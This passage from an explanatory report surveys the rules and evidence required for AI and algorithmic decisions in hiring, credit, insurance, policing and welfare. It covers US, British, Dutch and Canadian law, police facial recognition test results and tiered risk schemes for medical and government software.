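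The opinion also does not cover age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute. One of the best-known cases about hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns applicants over 40, and in May 2025 a federal court in California let it proceed as a collective action. Many states, including California and New York, have their own discrimination laws that cover disparate impact.

The main loss is in enforcement, because applicants rejected by an AI tool seldom know how it treated other applicants, while a federal investigator can demand the figures.

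### Credit

#### Does the model work for the bank?

For 15 years, US bank supervisors judged credit models by SR 11-7, a document the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. The supervisors asked banks to have models challenged by competent people who had not built them, and they divided validation into three parts.

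Conceptual soundness means that the model's design makes sense. A validator would ask why the loan model from earlier sections uses postcodes, and whether data from years of low unemployment can be used to predict defaults in a recession. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as customers, products and the economy change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened.

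Suppose the loan model predicts that 5 percent of 2,000 approved loans, or 100, will default, and 150 do. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 120 defaults, so the bank should investigate. But this comparison can't reveal wrongful refusals, because it covers only the loans the bank made. Supervisors care mostly about losses that could endanger a bank, and a wrongful refusal loses the bank only a little profit.

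On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text, which they expect to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents withdrawn that day, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

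The new guidance is explicitly optional. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The consultancy KPMG says supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, though they may have to wait until the damage is visible to act.

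The guidance covers conventional AI models such as the loan model but not generative or agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank that used a chat assistant to assess applicants would therefore have less specific guidance, even though the system is less predictable. The agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, so the gap may be temporary.

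#### Reasons for a refusal

Separately, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The lender has this duty whether it uses a complicated model or a loan officer to make the decision.

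Finding the principal reasons is harder than it sounds. The official commentary on the regulation lets lenders use different methods. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and another with all applicants. Suppose that the pass mark is 320 and an applicant scores 250:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
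|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 120 | 150 | 190 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 80 | 85 |
| Income | 90 | 95 | 110 |

The applicant loses the most points on length of credit history (40) when compared with those who barely passed, but on payment history (70) when compared with everyone. Both answers are accurate, though they point to different remedies. In a machine-learning model, factors interact, so the points for each factor are estimates, and different estimation methods can give different results.

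An accurate reason for a refusal does not show that the model is valid. A lender could truthfully tell people that it refused them because of their postcode, even if postcodes did not predict repayment. Reasons are still useful because they expose some errors. An applicant who is told they were refused because of a missed payment can check whether they missed one.

Regulation B directly requires validity in one situation, when lenders use an applicant's age in a scoring system. The system must be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and even then lenders may not count old age against anyone. Legislators could also let lenders use other sensitive variables in return for proof that the system works.

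### Insurance

Insurers charge different prices for different risks, so the law cannot simply ban unequal results. In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services sent insurers a circular letter on AI and data from outside sources, such as shopping habits. In it, the department interprets existing insurance law and asks for two kinds of evidence before an insurer uses either to decide whom to accept or what to charge.

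The insurer should be able to show a clear, statistically significant and rational relationship between the variables it uses and the risk it insures. This validity requirement applies even if no group does worse than another. The insurer should also test for disproportionate effects on protected groups. If it finds any, it has to identify a legitimate reason for them and look for a less discriminatory alternative, much as in a Title VII case.

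The letter encourages insurers to use several statistical measures, which can give different impressions of the same decisions. For example, if a life insurer accepts 98 percent of applicants from one group and 94 percent from another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.96, well above four-fifths. But people in the second group are three times as likely to be refused (6 percent versus 2 percent). An insurer free to pick one measure would presumably choose the ratio of acceptance rates.

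The letter sets no maximum gap. In a 2023 draft for life insurers, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed further tests if the gap in acceptance rates was statistically significant and at least five percentage points. The four-point gap in the example would have been below that threshold.

Insurers often don't know their customers' race. They can estimate it from surnames and addresses, but the estimates are sometimes wrong, and these errors tend to make real gaps between racial groups look smaller.

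### New York City, Colorado and California

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates either the share of people the tool selects or the share who score above the median, and compares the results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

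The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and continue to use the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant to sue. The audit also does not examine whether the tool predicts job performance, so a tool that scored people at random would do very well. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides human conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give the score less weight. Many employers also seem not to comply.

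Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and insurance. It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement that requires disclosure instead.

Colorado's new law removes the duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The remaining duties are mostly notice, record-keeping and human review, and they apply to tools that "materially influence" a decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine,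 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The attorney general has until 1 January to issue rules on disclosure. Insurers and creditors get special accommodations.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the new law voids contract terms that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these tools. This provision may matter more than the notices, because an employer and its software supplier will each have a reason to test the tool if neither can pass on the cost.

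California has two sets of rules. The first, its employment regulations, has been in force since October 2025 and applies the state's discrimination law to automated systems. The regulations do not require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer tested, how well, and what it did about the results. Careful testing can therefore help an employer's defence, and having no evidence is risky.

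California's privacy regulations will apply to automated decisions from January 2027. They cover decisions about jobs and loans but not insurance, and only when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Much of the data that banks hold is exempt. Companies must give notice, explain decisions on request and usually let people opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

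| Rules | Evidence that the tool works | Bias figure | Information for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | Yes, if there is an adverse impact | Yes | No |
| Bank model risk guidance | Expected, but not enforceable in itself | No | No |
| Regulation B | Only if the lender scores by age | No | Reasons for refusal |
| New York insurance letter | Yes | Yes, no maximum gap | Reasons for refusal or a worse price |
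| New York City | No | Yes, published, no minimum ratio | Notice before use |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | No | No | Notice and human review |
| California employment rules | Not required, but useful in court | Not required, but useful in court | No |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Only if an employer refuses the opt-out | No | Notice, explanation and usually an opt-out |

### Should companies make such predictions at all?

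In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that a large class of systems could ever be good enough to pass validation. These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future, and the prediction is then used to make a decision about that person. Wang and colleagues collected 47 examples and examined eight closely, including HireVue for hiring, Upstart for loans and Velogica for life insurance. Developers typically promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and Wang and colleagues argue that the systems fail by their developers' own standards.

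The tool is less accurate because it often predicts the wrong thing. An employer wants good staff, but the data record sales or how long people stayed, and a salesman who closes many deals may also drive away customers and colleagues. The data also cover only people whom a company accepted, such as the existing staff of HireVue's clients and Upstart's approved borrowers.

The predictions are only modestly accurate, even for the chosen target. HireVue's developers reported AUC values between 0.68 and 0.81. At 0.68, the tool ranks a successful employee below an unsuccessful one about a third of the time. Many causes of success at work arise after the prediction is made or aren't in the data, so a better algorithm may not help much.

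An accurate prediction can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose a borrower has a 5 percent chance of defaulting at 8 percent interest and a 12 percent chance at 20 percent interest, because the payments are higher. A model trained on people like her who paid 20 percent predicts a 12 percent risk, so the lender charges her 20 percent, which makes the prediction accurate. Outcomes analysis would count the prediction as a success.

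If default rates differ between two groups, a loan model that makes errors cannot meet every standard of fairness at once. Suppose that 10 percent of applicants in one group and 20 percent in another would default, and that in both groups the model refuses 80 percent of those who would default and half its refusals are right. Among 1,000 applicants from the first group, it wrongly refuses 80 of 900 good borrowers, or 9 percent. Among 1,000 from the second, it wrongly refuses 160 of 800, or 20 percent. The model could be adjusted to wrongly refuse the same share of good borrowers in both groups, but then at least one of the other two figures would differ between them.

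Giving people a proper appeal conflicts with the promise of efficiency, because someone has to explain each decision and review the complaint. People also learn to raise their credit scores without becoming more likely to repay, for instance by opening store credit cards.

The evidence of flaws is weaker for the three commercial systems, HireVue, Upstart and Velogica, than for the systems that courts and child welfare agencies use. Wang and colleagues rated each system on seven flaws. For the three commercial systems, they found concrete evidence in only 4 of 21 cases and partial or circumstantial evidence in the other 17. They attribute this largely to the companies' secrecy and a lack of research. That explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies has shown that these products have most of these flaws.

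They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify them. They accept a lower bar for private companies, partly because a rejected applicant can try another employer. Applicants have fewer alternatives if many employers buy the same tool.

#### Are people any better?

Removing the algorithm usually means giving the decision back to a recruiter, a loan officer or an underwriter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 2006 meta-analysis of 56 years of research, which found that statistical predictions were somewhat more accurate on average than those of clinicians in medicine and psychology. There is similar evidence from employers. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced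 a job test for low-skilled service work. New employees then stayed about 15 percent longer, and the more often managers overruled the test, the sooner the people they hired tended to leave.

This is a strong argument against simply banning the tools, though staying longer is the kind of convenient target that Wang and colleagues distrust. It is a weaker argument against their other alternatives. Across a range of tasks, short formulas that a person can work out by hand have done about as well as machine learning, and they are much easier to explain and contest. When places are scarce, an employer could set a minimum standard and draw lots among those who meet it, and so at least admit how little it can predict.

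The burden of proof seems to belong with the companies, since they have the data. But a developer should have to show that its system is better than the realistic alternative, not that it is perfect, and an employer that relies on unstructured interviews should have to meet the same standard. The four critics later joined a larger group of researchers for *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which focuses less on the accuracy of predictions and more on the effects of using them. This change of focus makes the dispute easier to settle by experiment.

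A lender could start by approving a small random sample of the people its model refuses. If it made 200 such loans of $1,000 each and 30 percent of the borrowers defaulted without repaying anything, it would lose about $60,000. It would also learn that about 70 percent of the people its model refuses would have repaid, give or take six percentage points. The loans would have to be small, because a default hurts the borrower too. This test would directly measure how often the model wrongly excludes people, but none of the rules in the table requires anything like it.

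## What must public authorities show before they use AI on people?

Public authorities face stricter legal requirements than companies because people can't choose a different police force or tax office, and because authorities, unlike companies, can arrest people or stop their benefits. A company may generally use AI unless a law forbids it, but an authority needs a legal basis, meaning a law that permits what it does. If its use of AI interferes with a right such as privacy, the authority often has to show that the interference is necessary and proportionate. Many countries also impose equality duties on authorities and give people a right to contest decisions.

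### Necessity and proportionality

In Europe, these tests come largely from the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the UK and every EU country. Article 8, which protects private life, lets an authority interfere only "in accordance with the law" and only as far as is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as preventing crime. That law must be public, clear enough for people to foresee how officials may use it, and strict enough to limit their discretion.

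British courts break proportionality down into four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure help to achieve it?
3. Would something less intrusive work about as well?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the right?

Suppose a city wants to scan every face at its railway station to find people with unpaid parking fines. It already has their addresses and could send a letter, so the plan fails the third question. A police plan to scan the same faces for one afternoon to find an abducted child might well pass. The software could be equally accurate in both cases. Accuracy matters mainly for the second question, because a scan that recognised hardly anyone would do little to help find the child or the people with fines.

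British authorities have a public sector equality duty, which requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. They must find out how their decisions affect different groups and take that into account, but the duty does not guarantee equal results. EU data protection law generally gives people the right to contest significant decisions that software makes about them without human involvement.

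### What US federal agencies must do

The main rules on AI for US federal agencies are in Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, access to housing or credit, or health. This applies even if a human makes the final decision. The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that are presumed to qualify, including identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a system doesn't qualify has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

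The previous administration put AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety in separate categories, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The memorandum combines the two categories, while Canada grades automated government decisions by their impact.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

- test it before use, in a way that reflects real conditions;
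- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor its performance and any harm it does;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that flags possibly fraudulent claims. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the agency can still test the model by submitting old claims whose outcome it knows. The impact assessment has to compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process, describe the data, and cover effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the model reviews the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. The memorandum doesn't limit how many honest claimants the model may flag, so the official has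 to decide whether the risk is acceptable without the kind of threshold used elsewhere.

Agencies can be exempted from the practices in two ways. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", but this is rarely possible when a camera scans a street. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This last ground is broad, and the agency itself decides whether it applies. The officer has to renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency has to publish a summary.

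If a high-impact use does not comply and has no waiver, the agency must safely discontinue it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the practices. It is hard to judge from their publications how well they comply. They must publish yearly inventories of their AI and summaries of their waivers and of decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, but they don't have to publish test results or impact assessments. An inventory can therefore show that an agency reports testing a fraud model, but not how many honest people the model flagged. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

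The memorandum also gives the public no rights. A claimant flagged by an untested model would have to sue under the Constitution or some other law. In Britain, by contrast, one member of the public got a police force's use of facial recognition declared unlawful.

### Police facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people who walk past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts an officer if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the software miss more people on the list.

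The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, measured this for the software that police in London and South Wales used. In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers walked through the crowds at five police deployments, passing the cameras about 4,000 times (Mansfield, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, 2023). NPL later ran the videos against a watchlist of about 178,000 police photographs, far larger than any in real use, to produce enough false alerts to study. The last column estimates the results for a crowd of 35,000, about the number on one of the London days, and a watchlist of 10,000. It assumes, as NPL does, that false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the watchlist.

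| Threshold | People on the watchlist recognised | False alerts per pass, test watchlist | False alerts in a crowd of 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | None seen in the test |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 5 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 9 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 23 |

If 20 people on the watchlist walk past, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 finds about two more of them and causes about 18 more false alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the two are wanted for, such as murder or shoplifting, and on what the police do to the people they stop by mistake.

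The 4,000 passes behind the zero in the first row were not independent, because each volunteer walked past about ten times, so the zero is weaker evidence than it appears. Both false alerts at 0.62, for example, came from the same person. If the test counts as only 405 independent trials, zero false alerts in the test is compatible with up to about 15 in the crowd of 35,000, although the other rows suggest that the real number is much lower.

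#### Differences between groups

At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 white. Black volunteers made only 29 percent of the passes, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.60, the software falsely matched seven people, four Asian and three Black. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at 0.60 and recommended a threshold at or above that level.

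The recommendation is sensible because it reduces false alerts for everyone, but seven people are too few to show that the software treats groups equally. If ethnicity made no difference, there would be only about a 2 percent chance that none of the seven was white, although picking out this comparison after seeing the results makes it look more significant than it is. The software also recognised Black women on the watchlist 83 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for everyone else on it. This difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance. NPL counts a system as equitable if the differences it finds are not significant, so a smaller test is easier to pass because it is less likely to detect a real difference.

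Equal treatment, like sensitivity, depends on the threshold setting as well as the software. NPL tested another live system at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63 on that system's own scale. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences between groups at 55 and 63, but does not report the same for 50.

#### Why the Court of Appeal found it unlawful

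South Wales Police used facial recognition to scan Ed Bridges's face while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest against the arms trade, according to the New Law Journal (2020). He was not on a watchlist, and the system deleted images of people who did not match anyone on it. He sued, and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020 (*R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable*, 2020). Tomlinson's *Case law* (2020) calls the case the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition and lists three grounds.

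The police force's use of the cameras was not in accordance with the law, because the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force's watchlist categories even included people about whom it wanted intelligence. More accurate software would have given officers more power without limiting that discretion.

The force's data protection impact assessment was also inadequate because the force had wrongly assumed that it was not infringing Article 8. Data protection law requires such an assessment before risky uses of personal data.

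Finally, the force had breached its equality duty by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the duty still applied even though the supplier kept details of its training data confidential. An officer looked at each match before acting on it, but this was not enough to meet the duty. The court did not find that the software was biased, but the force would have been in breach even if it were unbiased, because the police had not tried to find out.

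Bridges lost on proportionality. He argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned, but it held that a negligible effect on one person does not become more serious because many others experience it too. This reasoning suits one man's claim, but a legislature deciding whether to allow the technology should not rely on it, because almost no one the cameras scan is on the watchlist.

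#### The national database

The police also use facial recognition after a crime. They compare a picture, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The search has existed since 2013, but the Home Office did not commission a test of its fairness until the winter of 2023, more than three years after Bridges won. The minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the test would let forces assure themselves that they were meeting their equality duty (Jones, *Police*, 2025).

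The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results of a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914, where any match was false.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
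| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. The rate for white people was so low that it probably came from a single volunteer, so it is not a sound basis for calculating how many times worse the software is for other groups, but the difference is clear. At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the software found 98 percent of the Asian people, 91 percent of the white people and 87 percent of the Black people who were in the database.

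These errors affect different people. If the software misses the right person, a suspect may escape and a victim's case may go unsolved. A false match harms someone else whose photograph is in the database, because that person may become a suspect. The wrongly matched person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture being searched.

The mix of people the police search for therefore also affects who is falsely matched. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would be falsely returned as the top match at a threshold of 0.70 if the searches had the same mix as recent arrests. Black women accounted for only about 1 percent of the arrests but would make up 9 percent of these false candidates, compared with 37 percent when all groups are searched equally often. White men accounted for 69 percent of the arrests and would make up 29 percent of the false candidates.

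Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year before the report came out. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, they raised the match threshold to reduce it, then reversed the decision after forces complained that the share of searches producing potential matches had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. That drop doesn't settle who was right, because it doesn't show how many of the lost matches were correct. Security camera pictures are often worse than NPL's photographs, so a high threshold may well have made the police miss many real suspects. But the forces that wanted more leads strongly influenced how much bias was accepted, and the data protection regulator, the ICO, couldn't object at the time because nobody had told it. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National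 Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The Home Office points out that a trained operator and an investigating officer both check each potential match, and that forces treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence. NPL did not test these checks. They probably catch many errors, but the software picks out people because they look alike, so its mistakes are probably hard for humans to spot too. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

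The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm. In November 2026 it described the new algorithm as "without bias" and said that police forces could introduce it from 2027. The Home Office's other *Summary* (2025), on NPL's test of that algorithm, reports only that, at some settings, performance does not vary significantly between groups. Someone still has to choose one of those settings and keep to it when forces ask for more matches.

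#### The planned law

On 4 November 2026, the government announced that it would legislate. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies, and a new independent oversight body. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the police could use only technology that has passed rigorous, independent tests for bias, and would have to follow a statutory code of practice. They could use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. In extreme cases, the new body could seek an injunction to stop a force using the technology.

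These plans address most of what went wrong in South Wales but are less clear about proportionality and efficacy. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plans but asks how necessity and proportionality will be measured under the law, and who will decide whether a particular use works. By mid-November the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

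There is still little evidence on efficacy. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, and that crime there fell by 10.5 percent compared with the year before. The arrests show that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime shows little about their effect without a comparison, such as a similar area with no cameras. At the Notting Hill Carnival, the police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching their conditions. The software may have identified all 86 correctly, but accuracy alone would not make it proportionate to stop the other 79. A parliamentary committee opened an inquiry in late November into whether police technology delivers its intended benefits (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026).

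### A welfare system that nobody could check

Dutch authorities used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for benefit, tax and employment fraud. It linked up to 17 categories of government data about residents, such as their work, debts and housing, and a secret risk model selected people for investigation. The government had passed legislation specifically for SyRI, so the system had a firmer legal basis than South Wales Police had. Civil rights groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated Article 8 and was not binding.

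The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance with privacy, because SyRI was too opaque for anyone to verify. The state disclosed neither the model nor its risk indicators, for fear that fraudsters would adapt, and it did not automatically inform people when the system flagged them. They therefore could not easily contest the result. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts.

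The court did not decide whether SyRI was effective at finding fraud or whether it had in fact discriminated, and could hardly have done so without seeing the model. It also left open whether the legislation was clear and foreseeable enough, because the lack of safeguards was sufficient to decide the case.

Better evidence might have helped the state, but probably not enough. Suppose the state had shown that investigators found fraud in 200 of 1,000 households that SyRI flagged and in 20 of 1,000 that they picked at random. That would have been good evidence that the system helped to achieve its aim. But investigators would also have found no fraud in 800 of the households that SyRI flagged, and none of those households could have learned why the system chose them.

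## How do the definitions change as the stakes rise?

Suppose a fraud model like SyRI is right about one in five of the households it flags. That may be good enough if an official only asks each household for a payslip, which takes the honest ones half an hour, but it is not nearly good enough if the authority stops their benefits. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so whether it is accurate enough depends on what happens to the people it flags.

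### The cost of each mistake

Let $p$ be the probability that a prediction is correct, for example that a flagged patient really is ill. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Acting on the prediction has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and ignoring it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is therefore better if

$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

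If missing an illness is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, and a doctor should order further tests for anyone with a higher chance of being ill. If detaining someone wrongly is 19 times as bad as failing to detain someone dangerous, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. A probability of 30 percent is then plenty for the tests and far too little for the detention. (The law may also forbid detaining people on the strength of a prediction, however confident it is.)

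The same reasoning can show how heavily an existing choice weighs one kind of error against another. In Greater Manchester, clinicians chose 32 abnormalities that would move a chest X-ray up the queue, rather than 18 or 41. Per 10,000 X-rays, going from 18 to 32 catches about 5 more cancers and adds about 1,080 false alarms. Going from 32 to 41 would catch only 1.4 more cancers and add about 1,620 false alarms. Choosing 32 makes sense if missing a cancer is between roughly 210 and 1,160 times as bad as a false alarm. That range is plausible, since a false alarm there only means the X-ray is read sooner.

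The formula assumes that the probabilities are reliable. If a model gives a group of patients a 6 percent chance of being ill but only 1 percent of them are, a threshold of 5 percent sends too many people for tests. The formula also assumes agreement about how much harm each kind of error does, which is rare when the errors harm different people. A bank loses money when a borrower defaults, while a wrongful refusal mainly harms the applicant.

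### Six things that can change

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If both become 1,000 times larger, it stays where it was, but each mistake now does 1,000 times as much damage, so it is worth spending far more to prevent one. That is the basic reason to demand better evidence and closer supervision as the stakes rise. The table gives invented requirements for two uses of a benefits model:

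| | Asking for a missing document | Stopping a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated error rate | 1 in 20 honest claimants gets a needless letter | 1 in 10,000 honest claimants loses the benefit |
| Comparator | Letters to claimants picked at random | Experienced case officers |
| Kind of study | Test on old claims | Trial on new claims, with officers deciding the same cases separately |
| Assessor | The agency's own staff | Outside experts who publish their findings |
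| Human role | An official helps if the claimant complains | An official makes every decision |
| Monitoring | A yearly sample | Monthly checks, including every successful appeal |

Real schemes usually sort uses into a few tiers and change only some of these things from one tier to the next.

### Four graded schemes

#### Medical software

The best-known matrix for medical software comes from IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). IMDRF, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. One axis of the matrix is how serious the patient's situation is, and the other is what the software's output is for:

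| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Output that treats or diagnoses leads to action immediately or soon. Output that drives management guides the next test or treatment, and output that informs management leads to no action in the near term. Software that analyses brain scans to decide how to treat an acute stroke is in category IV. The X-ray tool sorts patients, which counts as driving management. It is therefore in category III if suspected lung cancer is a critical situation, and in category II if suspected lung cancer is only a serious one.

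The matrix is not a regulatory classification, so each regulator must decide what evidence a category requires. IMDRF (2025) later built on it in a longer document on software-specific risks. According to DLA Piper (2024), the draft of that document covered more kinds of software and assessed risk differently.

#### Digital health in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on what is worth buying. Its framework dates from 2018, and the current version has three tiers, which NICE's *Section B* describes:

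- **Tier A** saves staff time or money and has no measurable effect on individual patients' health, such as software that manages staffing.
- **Tier B** helps people to communicate, keep a health diary or live more healthily, such as an app with general advice on sleep.
- **Tier C** informs or drives clinical management, diagnoses or treats, in four groups that follow the IMDRF matrix.

The X-ray tool is in tier C, because it uses individual patients' data to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first.

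NICE's *Section C* sets 21 standards, of which 17 apply to tier A, 20 to tier B and all 21 to tier C. The one standard that applies to tier C but not tier B requires evidence that the product is effective. NICE expects real-world evidence of the claimed benefits in every tier, so even the staffing software needs evidence that it saves time.

The original version graded the evidence more finely. Covington's *NICE Adopts Evidence Standards for the Development and Assessment of Digital Health* (2018) reports that a plausible explanation of how the product works could be enough in the lowest tier, while best practice in the highest tier was a randomised trial in a setting relevant to the UK, against a relevant comparator.

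#### AI evidence about drugs

Drug companies also use AI to produce evidence for regulators, for instance to predict which patients will suffer a side effect. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to judge the "credibility" of such models, meaning trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance in a particular context of use. A company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. It then rates the risk as low, medium or high (Faegre Drinker, 2025), based on model influence (how much the AI's output counts compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad the result of a wrong decision would be).

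BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes FDA's example of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. A model decides which trial participants stay in hospital for monitoring and which go home. The model's influence is high because it alone makes the decision, and the consequence of an error is high because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it. If doctors also examined every participant and could keep anyone in hospital, the model's influence would fall, but a wrong decision would be just as dangerous.

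A higher rating calls for closer oversight, fuller documentation and stricter performance criteria, but the company still has to propose the figures. In August 2026, Covington still described the guidance as a draft and compared its matrix to the two axes in FDA's paper on generative devices.

#### Government decisions in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support federal decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests. Departments score each system with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A score of up to 25 percent of the maximum puts the system at Level I, up to 50 percent at Level II, up to 75 percent at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV.

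| Level | Typical effect of the decision | Expert review before use | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little, reversible and brief | None | System may decide | Nobody above the programme |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | At least one expert | System may decide | Nobody above the programme |
| III | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert | Human | Head of the department |
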